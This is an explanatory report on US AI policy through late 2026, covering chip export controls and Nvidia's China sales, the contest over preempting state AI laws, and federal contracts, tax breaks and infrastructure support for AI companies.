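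Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026. That was about 2% of its $115.8 billion in revenue. If the tariff applied to the full amount, the government received about $600 million.

### The policy after Huang's departure

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, while under scrutiny for his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed illegally diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Two days before Huang resigned, Trump had urged him to fight for his job, according to a New York Times report cited in Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). Nvidia's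 board has since ruled out his return.

On November 16 the administration released the rule that replaced Biden's, and it took effect three days later. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could often rent the same chip in a foreign data center. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with a large amount of computing power, equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Data centers that already do this have 90 days to get a license. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

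The same rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights. The diffusion rule would have limited chip exports to all five of those countries as well, so the Trump administration had dropped a worldwide system it considered burdensome and then restored part of it where it thought smuggling was most likely.

The rule also exposed a dispute inside the government. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. ABC News reported that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed to protect relations with China, and that Trump said he understood both sides.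 In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments defended their record and said the investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024.

On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The US government still allows H200 sales case by case. Nvidia also created a board committee to oversee export controls. China's Commerce Ministry objected to the new American rule, saying it departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

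The new limits on foreign data centers could cost Nvidia much more than losing the H200 trade. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the limits could cut the company's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, Technopolis News reported. Even the lower figure is more than four times what Nvidia would earn from a year of Hopper sales to China at the latest quarter's rate. Kress said that demand for newer chips would make up for any losses.

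### Opposition in Congress

Congress may soon go further than the administration. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Lawmakers attach other measures to defense bills because Congress passes one every year. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that three export measures aimed at China were going into the bill. Banks's act would let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China. The Chip Security Act would have the government track chips to stop smuggling, and the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on equipment for Chinese chipmakers.

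Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip measures, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned that the companies' profits could override national security.

Nvidia had won a similar fight a year earlier. It had lobbied hard against a proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, and in December 2025 congressional leaders left it out of the previous defense bill. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy very large numbers of Nvidia's chips, had supported the proposal.

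This time the lobbying seems to be failing. After Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus on limiting chip exports. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them in the defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The bill would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, for at least 18 months. Current policy already keeps those chips out of China, so the bill would mainly prevent Trump from reversing that policy. Congress had not passed the bill as of December 4.

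### Do these changes help the United States against China?

The administration argues that the American lead is small and that any work on compliance takes effort away from improving models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made this argument more persuasive in January 2025 by releasing a model that came close to the best American ones, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. If Chinese developers are only months behind, rules that delay American developers by a few months could end the American lead.

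The argument is stronger against strict rules than against the ones Trump repealed, because filing reports and sharing test results costs very little compared with training a frontier model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A better defense of the repeal is that reporting duties tend to grow. Once an agency collects test results, it will be under pressure to act on bad ones, and a reporting system can turn into a licensing system. This is speculation about what later officials would have done, but it is not unreasonable, since Sam Altman and some members of Congress had proposed licensing in 2023.

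Critics reply that an administration worried about a narrow lead shouldn't let China buy the chips that would most help it catch up. Chinese companies have plenty of good engineers and data, but they can't make enough advanced chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Some conservatives who generally support Trump's AI policies also opposed the sales, because they saw computing power as America's clearest advantage.

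Huang answered that export bans create competitors, because Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, whose chips and software will improve as more people use them. He called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Tao and Chi that Nvidia could face tougher competition in China even if the United States later eased its restrictions, because developers are already adapting their software to Chinese hardware.

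China's behavior since 2025 weakens Huang's argument that selling chips to a country keeps it dependent. That works only if the country's government lets companies buy the chips, and Beijing turned away most of the H200s. For the same reason, the H200 decision helped China less than critics feared. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, and an export lawyer suggested that the training may have taken place in data centers outside China. If so, the argument over the H200 distracted people from a bigger gap in the controls, which the administration mostly left alone until November 2026.

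### How much do the political ties explain?

The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order long before most frontier developers tried to befriend Trump, so their ties to him don't explain the repeal. Trump had promised the repeal to his base, so it, at least, contradicts technology policy expert Isabel Sunderland's statement to The Star that the administration "has picked the tech industry to win, contrary to its own base".

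People from the industry helped write the Action Plan, and its contents suited most companies. But it also included the government testing Anthropic wanted, so in July 2025 the administration would still adopt ideas from a company with weak ties to Trump.

The chip decisions are the best evidence of influence. Letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China went against the views of many Republicans in Congress and the interests of Amazon and Microsoft, which were also courting Trump. A government that only wanted to slow China down would probably not have allowed the sales. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said Trump was using his "close relationships with private-sector titans" to secure American dominance in technology.

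However, Huang's access didn't prevent the H20 ban of April 2025, and when Trump did approve the sales, he demanded a share of the revenue. Trump also had his own reasons to approve them, since he wanted a trade truce with China and could offer chips in return. The scandal probably hastened the November 2026 rule, which Bessent and others already wanted. The rule came four days after Huang resigned, so his departure may have removed an obstacle, but officials could hardly have written such a complicated rule in four days, and lawyers had expected parts of it.

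If Nvidia did change Trump's mind, it probably didn't do so through donations, since it isn't among the known AI donors to MAGA Inc. Huang had repeated chances to argue his case to the president in person, which a large donation doesn't guarantee.

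## Why has the campaign to override state AI laws met so much resistance?

Most of the large AI companies asked the Trump administration in March 2025 to override state AI laws, and Trump tried to do it. By early December 2026 he hadn't succeeded. A president can't repeal a state law, Congress hadn't passed any of the proposals to override state AI laws, and some of the most determined opponents were Republicans.

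### The argument for a single rule

Most AI products are available in every state, so their makers have to follow every state's rules. State legislators introduced over a thousand AI bills in 2025 and, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), even more in 2026. Most such bills fail, but companies have to track them all.

To comply with state AI laws, a company's lawyers first work out which ones apply. That can depend on how much computing power went into a model, the company's revenue, or whether a product helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The company then writes the documents each law requires, sets up a way to report incidents by each state's deadline, and keeps records in case a state attorney general asks for them. If two states' rules conflict, it must offer different versions of the product or follow the stricter rule everywhere, so a large state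 can set policy for the whole country. Many Republicans dislike this because the state is usually California, which has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

Supporters of a single national rule often say that state laws hurt start-ups most, since they can't afford many lawyers. This is a good argument against laws like Colorado's, which covers businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it, but a poor one against the California and New York laws on frontier models, whose main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

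Many opponents of preemption would accept a national rule, but they don't want to lose the state rules before one exists. There is still no federal statute on frontier models, so overriding state laws without replacing them would leave developers subject to general laws on matters such as fraud, but no law would require them to publish safety plans or report dangerous incidents.

Supporters of a pause on state AI laws say it would give Congress time to write a good federal standard. Opponents think companies currently have a reason to accept federal regulation, because they would get rid of state regulation in exchange, and that they would fight it once the state laws were gone.

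### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions, and it put no new federal duties on developers. The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

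The Senate can pass this kind of budget bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but only if each provision affects federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. States could have kept enforcing their AI laws by giving up the money.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to preserve her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and people's voices and likenesses. But the exemptions didn't cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so the moratorium could still have blocked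 the laws they were meant to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and proposed removing the moratorium altogether.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, but that margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear he had lost. Still, the moratorium couldn't get 50 votes in a Republican Senate, even as part of a bill that Trump badly wanted.

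### The defense bill

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried again in November 2025, looking for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump publicly urged Congress to pass "one federal standard", either in that bill or in a separate one. A defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so this attempt required Democratic support as well as Republican unity.

Republicans still hadn't agreed on what the federal standard would be, so critics treated the proposal to override state AI laws as another moratorium. In early December, Scalise said the defense bill wasn't the right place for the proposal. About a week later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

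### What Executive Order 14365 directs

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It gives three reasons for acting against state laws: they create 50 different sets of rules, some force ideological bias into models, and some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. It then gives instructions to several parts of the government.

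- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It can argue that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are unlawful for some other reason.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, it had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
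- The Commerce Department also had 90 days to make states on the list ineligible for part of the federal broadband program, as far as the law allows. The threat covers "non-deployment" money, which is what remains after a state has paid to build its networks.
- Every agency must review its discretionary grants and decide whether it can deny them to states with conflicting AI laws. A state that already has such a law could keep a grant by promising not to enforce the law while the grant lasts.
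- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It has to begin within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list.
- Two White House advisers must draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

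The order's exemptions for state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI apply only to the draft law for Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from challenging a child safety law, although the White House said it wouldn't target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

### What an order can do to a state law

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but only if it comes from the Constitution, a treaty, a statute or a regulation that a statute authorizes. A president's instruction to his own officials therefore cannot override state law. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized headlines that said Trump had blocked state AI laws, since companies still had to obey all of them after his instruction.

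An executive order can tell officials to use the powers they already have, but those powers are limited. The argument about interstate commerce became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The argument about existing federal regulations is also hard to win, because the administration had spent the year removing federal AI rules, which left few for a state law to conflict with.

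Withholding money is also legally risky. Congress decides what federal money is for, and courts expect conditions on grants to be clear and related to the program's purpose. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 to connect homes to the internet, and the statute doesn't mention state AI laws. The administration seems to have anticipated this objection, because the order requires the Commerce Department to explain how conflicting AI laws threaten broadband networks.

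The FTC's part depends on an unusual theory that a company deceives its customers when it obeys a state law requiring it to change a model's truthful answers, so the federal ban on deception overrides the state law. Trump's order uses Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as its example, but that law covers decisions such as whom to hire or give a mortgage, which aren't true or false in the way answers are. An FTC policy statement also doesn't bind the courts. The FCC regulates communications networks, and it isn't clear that Congress ever gave it power over AI developers.

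The threats could still work without a victory in court. A state that depends on federal grants might weaken a bill to avoid a fight, and a company might delay spending on compliance.

### Missed deadlines and one lawsuit

The Commerce Department missed its March 11, 2026 deadline to publish the list, and still hadn't published it when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) that spring. The delay held up other parts of the order, since the FCC doesn't have to start until the list appears and the broadband penalty applies only to states on it. ABC News reported that, as of mid-June, the White House had not indicated that it had withheld money from any state.

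Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the lawsuit 15 days later. This appears to be the government's first court case over a state AI law since the order, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The government hadn't publicly announced any other such case by early December.

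The law requires developers and users of AI to prevent unintentional discrimination in areas such as lending, hiring and student admissions. The Justice Department (2026) argued that this violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because the law allows some discrimination meant to increase diversity. It didn't rely on interstate commerce or federal preemption, the two grounds that Trump's order names. A victory would therefore do little to threaten state laws on catastrophic risks, which don't deal with discrimination.

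Colorado agreed not to enforce its law against xAI until the court decides whether to suspend it, Jenner & Block reported. State legislators also worked on a bill to remove mandatory bias audits and delay the law until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Colorado had already postponed the law once, and efforts to amend it were under way before xAI sued, so the lawsuit may have encouraged the legislators but wasn't the original cause.

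The case clearly shows xAI and the administration working toward the same goal, but it is weak evidence of favoritism because Trump had singled out the Colorado law in his order four months earlier. The Justice Department didn't tell Axios whether the task force was behind its decision to join the case (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

### Why Republicans disagree

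Republicans who support preemption, such as Cruz, argue that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. They also don't want Democratic states to write the rules for an industry that is competing with China.

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called preemption a subsidy to big technology companies. He said it would stop states from protecting children, preventing online censorship of political speech, and dealing with data centers that strain local power and water supplies. When Trump turned to an executive order instead, DeSantis pointed out that an order can't override a state legislature. The Florida Senate passed his proposed AI bill of rights in 2026, but the Republican leaders of the state House preferred to leave AI regulation to the federal government.

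Steve Bannon's objections are more about who benefits, which fits his complaint about crony capitalism. He campaigned against the moratorium and dismissed the executive order as unenforceable. Unlike DeSantis, he has no state government to defend, and many of his complaints would apply equally to a weak federal law.

The administration tried to answer some of these concerns. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, promised that preemption wouldn't affect child safety, and the order says that a national law should protect children, copyrights and communities and prevent censorship. Critics still wanted to know who would decide which laws counted as child safety laws.

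A dispute in Utah soon tested the promise. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced a bill that would have protected whistleblowers and made frontier developers publish plans for managing serious risks and protecting children. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader in a short memo that the bill was "unfixable" and went against Trump's AI agenda. Fiefia and his allies saw the bill as an ordinary use of a state's power to protect families, and Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had defended states' right to regulate AI. The bill died when the legislature's session ended in March.

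A short memo may have achieved more in Utah than the task force, the funding threat and the missing list did in any other state, although legislatures reject bills for many reasons and AI companies also opposed the Utah bill. Republican legislators have to consider Trump's popularity with their own voters, a pressure that legislators in Democratic states don't face.

### What the states enacted meanwhile

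The states didn't wait for Congress. Three of them passed similar laws on the most advanced models.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
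| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

A safety framework explains how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. All three laws leave most details to the developer. None requires a license to train or release a model, so they are much milder than the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

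New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order. She had negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. A super PAC with AI industry donors later spent heavily to defeat Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors.

The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican support. Its sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

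These laws are similar, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork. A developer can write one safety framework and adjust it for each state. SB 53 lets a company meet its incident-reporting rule by following an equivalent federal standard, if California officials approve one. But twenty laws would be harder to manage than three, and Illinois has already added an audit that the others don't require. Industry groups worry more about future state laws than about what the current ones require.

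### From a framework to a bargain

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress the recommendations that Trump's order had called for. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that place undue burdens on AI, and to stop states from regulating model development or penalizing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. Under its proposal, states could keep general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers, control where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI.

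The framework was more detailed than the moratorium and would have spared more state laws. But it opposed creating a new federal AI regulator and proposed few new safety duties for frontier developers, so it didn't resolve the main objection to preemption.

The next serious proposal offered more in return for overriding state laws. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but apparently not laws on their use, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the privacy association IAPP. The sponsors argued that companies shouldn't have to "navigate dozens of different legal regimes" and that people in every state should have the same protections, as Axios reported in *What's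 inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, described the draft as a compromise. Obernolte accepted real duties for developers, while Trahan, who had long wanted more oversight, accepted broad preemption. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

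Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the safety parts and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official at the Commerce Department. According to a release on Capitol Releases, the sponsors had narrowed the preemption, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that opposed the June draft, now endorsed the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

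Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, negotiated separately in the Senate. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would override state AI laws. In return, it would make companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent harm and let the government block unsafe models. Those provisions went much further than the three state laws. According to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, the talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

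Congress hadn't passed any of these proposals by early December. The FRONTIER Act can technically still pass until this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, but after that its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The resistance has changed what supporters of preemption are willing to offer. In May 2025 they wanted ten years without state AI laws and offered no federal safety rules in return. By September 2026 Cruz was negotiating over a federal power to block models. Defeats in Congress contributed to this change, as did serious AI incidents in the summer of 2026.

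### Where the companies stand

The companies disagree more about what they would accept in exchange for a national rule than about whether they want one. When OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for one in March 2025, the federal duties on offer were voluntary or light. That August, OpenAI urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed safety agreements with the federal government or followed the European Union's code of practice. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt.

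In 2025, Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against the moratorium, which irritated White House officials, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a national transparency standard instead. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published safety policies although no federal statute required it, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53.

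Anthropic never opposed preemption outright. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, it wrote that Congress shouldn't preempt state law without passing a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposed framework. It wanted any preemption to be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but not child safety or civil rights laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Independent evaluators would check developers and their models and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department.

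The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although both would preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators wouldn't need a license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim did credit the bill with better provisions on company security and on AI systems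 that automate AI research.

The most serious criticism was of a provision in Anthropic's draft that would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't stop them from doing so. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said Anthropic's provision would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

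Anthropic replied that the bill contained the same "sensible policies" it had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). By that account, the company had kept to its own condition for preemption. The bill was also stronger than California's SB 53 in one way, since SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluations. But a federal law can start out stronger than the state laws it overrides and still be a bad trade if AI improves quickly, because states couldn't respond to new risks and Congress rarely revises its laws.

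After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. But Anthropic didn't give up on preemption or withdraw the rest of the bill.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer quoted by Hashim, thought Anthropic had come to worry more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, and the Commerce Department had restricted its most advanced ones in June, so the company had reason to want the executive branch to have to go through a court before acting against it. It also had a commercial reason, because it would have to comply with all three state laws from January 2027.

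Meanwhile, state officials were becoming more willing to sue developers. On November 15, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

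## What federal money and support have AI companies received?

Frontier developers appear to have received little cash from the Trump administration. Tax cuts, faster permits and access to federal land and data may be worth far more to them than contracts, but nobody publishes a total. Some of the largest sums Trump has announced with company leaders were private money.

The different kinds of support are hard to add up. If a company repays a $1 billion federal loan, taxpayers may lose nothing, while a $1 billion grant costs them the full amount.

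| Form of support | How it helps a company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The government pays for a product or service | Defense Department awards of up to $200 million each |
| Grant | The company gets money it doesn't have to repay | Grants for chip factories, mostly from Biden's time |
| Tax provision | The company pays less tax, or pays it later | Immediate deductions for servers and other equipment |
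| Loan or guarantee | The company can borrow more cheaply | A $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear reactor that will supply Microsoft |
| Equity stake | The company gets cash for its shares, and perhaps political protection | The government's stake in Intel |
| Land, data and computing | The company can use assets that it couldn't easily buy | The Genesis Mission |
| Faster permits | A data center starts earning money sooner | An order of July 2025 |

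### Stargate

Stargate, which Trump announced at the White House on January 21, 2025, is the main example of a privately funded plan with presidential backing in the form of an announcement. Lockwood's notes on AI infrastructure list the partners as OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. The companies promised to spend $500 billion over four years on data centers for OpenAI, beginning with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was to manage the finances and OpenAI the operations.

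The federal government pledged no money. Trump promised to help the companies get electricity, through emergency declarations if necessary. Construction of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024, when Biden was president. Elon Musk, who was working for Trump at the time, wrote within hours of the announcement that the partners didn't have the money.

More than a year later, the joint venture had no staff and wasn't developing any data centers, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which summarized reporting by The Information. The partners had argued about who was responsible for what. Meanwhile, OpenAI had used the Stargate name for a series of separate deals. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge,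 and Stargate*. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In September the companies showed journalists and Senator Ted Cruz around the half-finished Abilene complex and announced five more sites, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025).

The original venture stalled, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which uses satellite images and company documents, found activity at all seven American data center sites in April 2026. The sites are supposed to exceed 9 gigawatts in total by 2029, close to New York City's peak demand. Only the Abilene site was running then, at about 0.3 gigawatts, or 3% of the planned total.

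The Abilene site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of trouble with power and cooling equipment, and its third and fourth buildings missed their March 2026 completion date and still weren't running in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. OpenAI gave up a planned expansion there, and Microsoft took the space.

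In August 2026 OpenAI leased a much larger campus, of 10 gigawatts, from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). This is probably the 10-gigawatt campus that SB Energy announced in March on Energy Department land in southern Ohio, next to gas plants that Japan agreed to finance as part of a trade deal with Trump. If so, the government's contribution to OpenAI's data centers is much more concrete than it was at the first announcement, because it now includes a site and foreign money for the power supply.

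### Defense contracts

In June 2025 the Defense Department announced an award of up to $200 million to OpenAI for AI prototypes for office work and combat. A month later the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies were to develop agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as produce text.

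The department would spend the $800 million total often given in news reports only if it used every option in all four contracts. It legally committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start, according to Breaking Defense (2025). *HQ08832590012*, a page in the contract database HigherGov, shows almost the same amount on March 31, 2026. By then the department had extended OpenAI's contract by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded value by one dollar. The department also initially committed $1,999,998 to Anthropic, according to HigherGov.

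OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year when it won the award, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025). The full $200 million would have been 2% of a year's revenue, and the $2 million was 0.02%. The $200 million ceiling was more important to xAI, since it equaled about 6% of the company's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion.

US Cyber Command also gave OpenAI a smaller contract in October 2025 for training on an AI platform, and committed the full $3.5 million at once, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That was more than the government had committed under OpenAI's better-known contract, which has a much larger headline value.

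Public records are incomplete because agencies can buy a developer's models through a cloud company or another contractor, and they don't publish the details of classified work. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network after Anthropic's relationship with the department collapsed over surveillance and autonomous weapons (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026)). Two months later, Claypool pointed out that the companies and the government hadn't disclosed the full terms.

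Federal agencies have generally committed much less money to AI contracts than the contracts allow. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. The contracts could be worth up to $91.8 billion, but agencies had committed only $7.2 billion, or about 8%. The Defense Department accounted for almost 99% of the potential value.

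These figures are much higher than those for the previous period, when agencies committed $675 million. But about half of the later period fell under Biden, so Trump's policies can't explain all of the growth. Most of the money may not have gone to frontier developers. Denford and his co-authors found that large, established vendors dominated, and their earlier research had identified Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture as large firms entering the market. The search misses contracts that involve AI without mentioning it and counts some in which AI is only a small part of the work.

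### Chatbots for a dollar

The government's other well-known AI deals brought the companies almost no money at first. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced that each agency could use ChatGPT for a year for $1. Six days later it announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA 2025). Google soon offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents.

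Software companies often give away a product to win customers who will pay later. Once government workers build a chatbot into their routines, their employer has to pay the normal price or retrain them. The companies can also tell private customers that the government trusts their products. Laura Stanton, who runs the agency's purchasing service, explained the deals by saying that federal agencies wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy purchase.

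The trial period is now ending. GSA announced a 27-month agreement for ChatGPT, due to start on October 1, 2026, under which agencies pay for what they use at half the usual price, with no minimum spend. GSA says its AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion and given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. That is $400 per employee, but the actual savings are smaller if agencies wouldn't have bought the tools at full price.

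### Tax cuts for equipment

The tax and spending law of July 2025 permanently allows businesses to deduct the full cost of most new equipment from their taxable income in the year they start using it. This is probably worth more to the largest AI companies than all their Defense Department contracts. A 2017 law had allowed the full deduction temporarily, but the share that businesses could deduct in the first year was shrinking toward zero.

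Suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion of servers. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so deducting the full cost reduces that year's tax by $210 million. Under the ordinary schedule, the company would deduct about $200 million in the first year, saving $42 million, and the remaining $168 million in savings would come over the next five years. The law gives the company that $168 million sooner, much like an interest-free loan, without changing the total deduction. A company that buys more servers every year can keep putting off part of its tax bill.

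The law also let companies once again immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States and raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25% to 35%. Meta told investors in October 2025 that it expected to pay much less federal tax in cash that year and later years.

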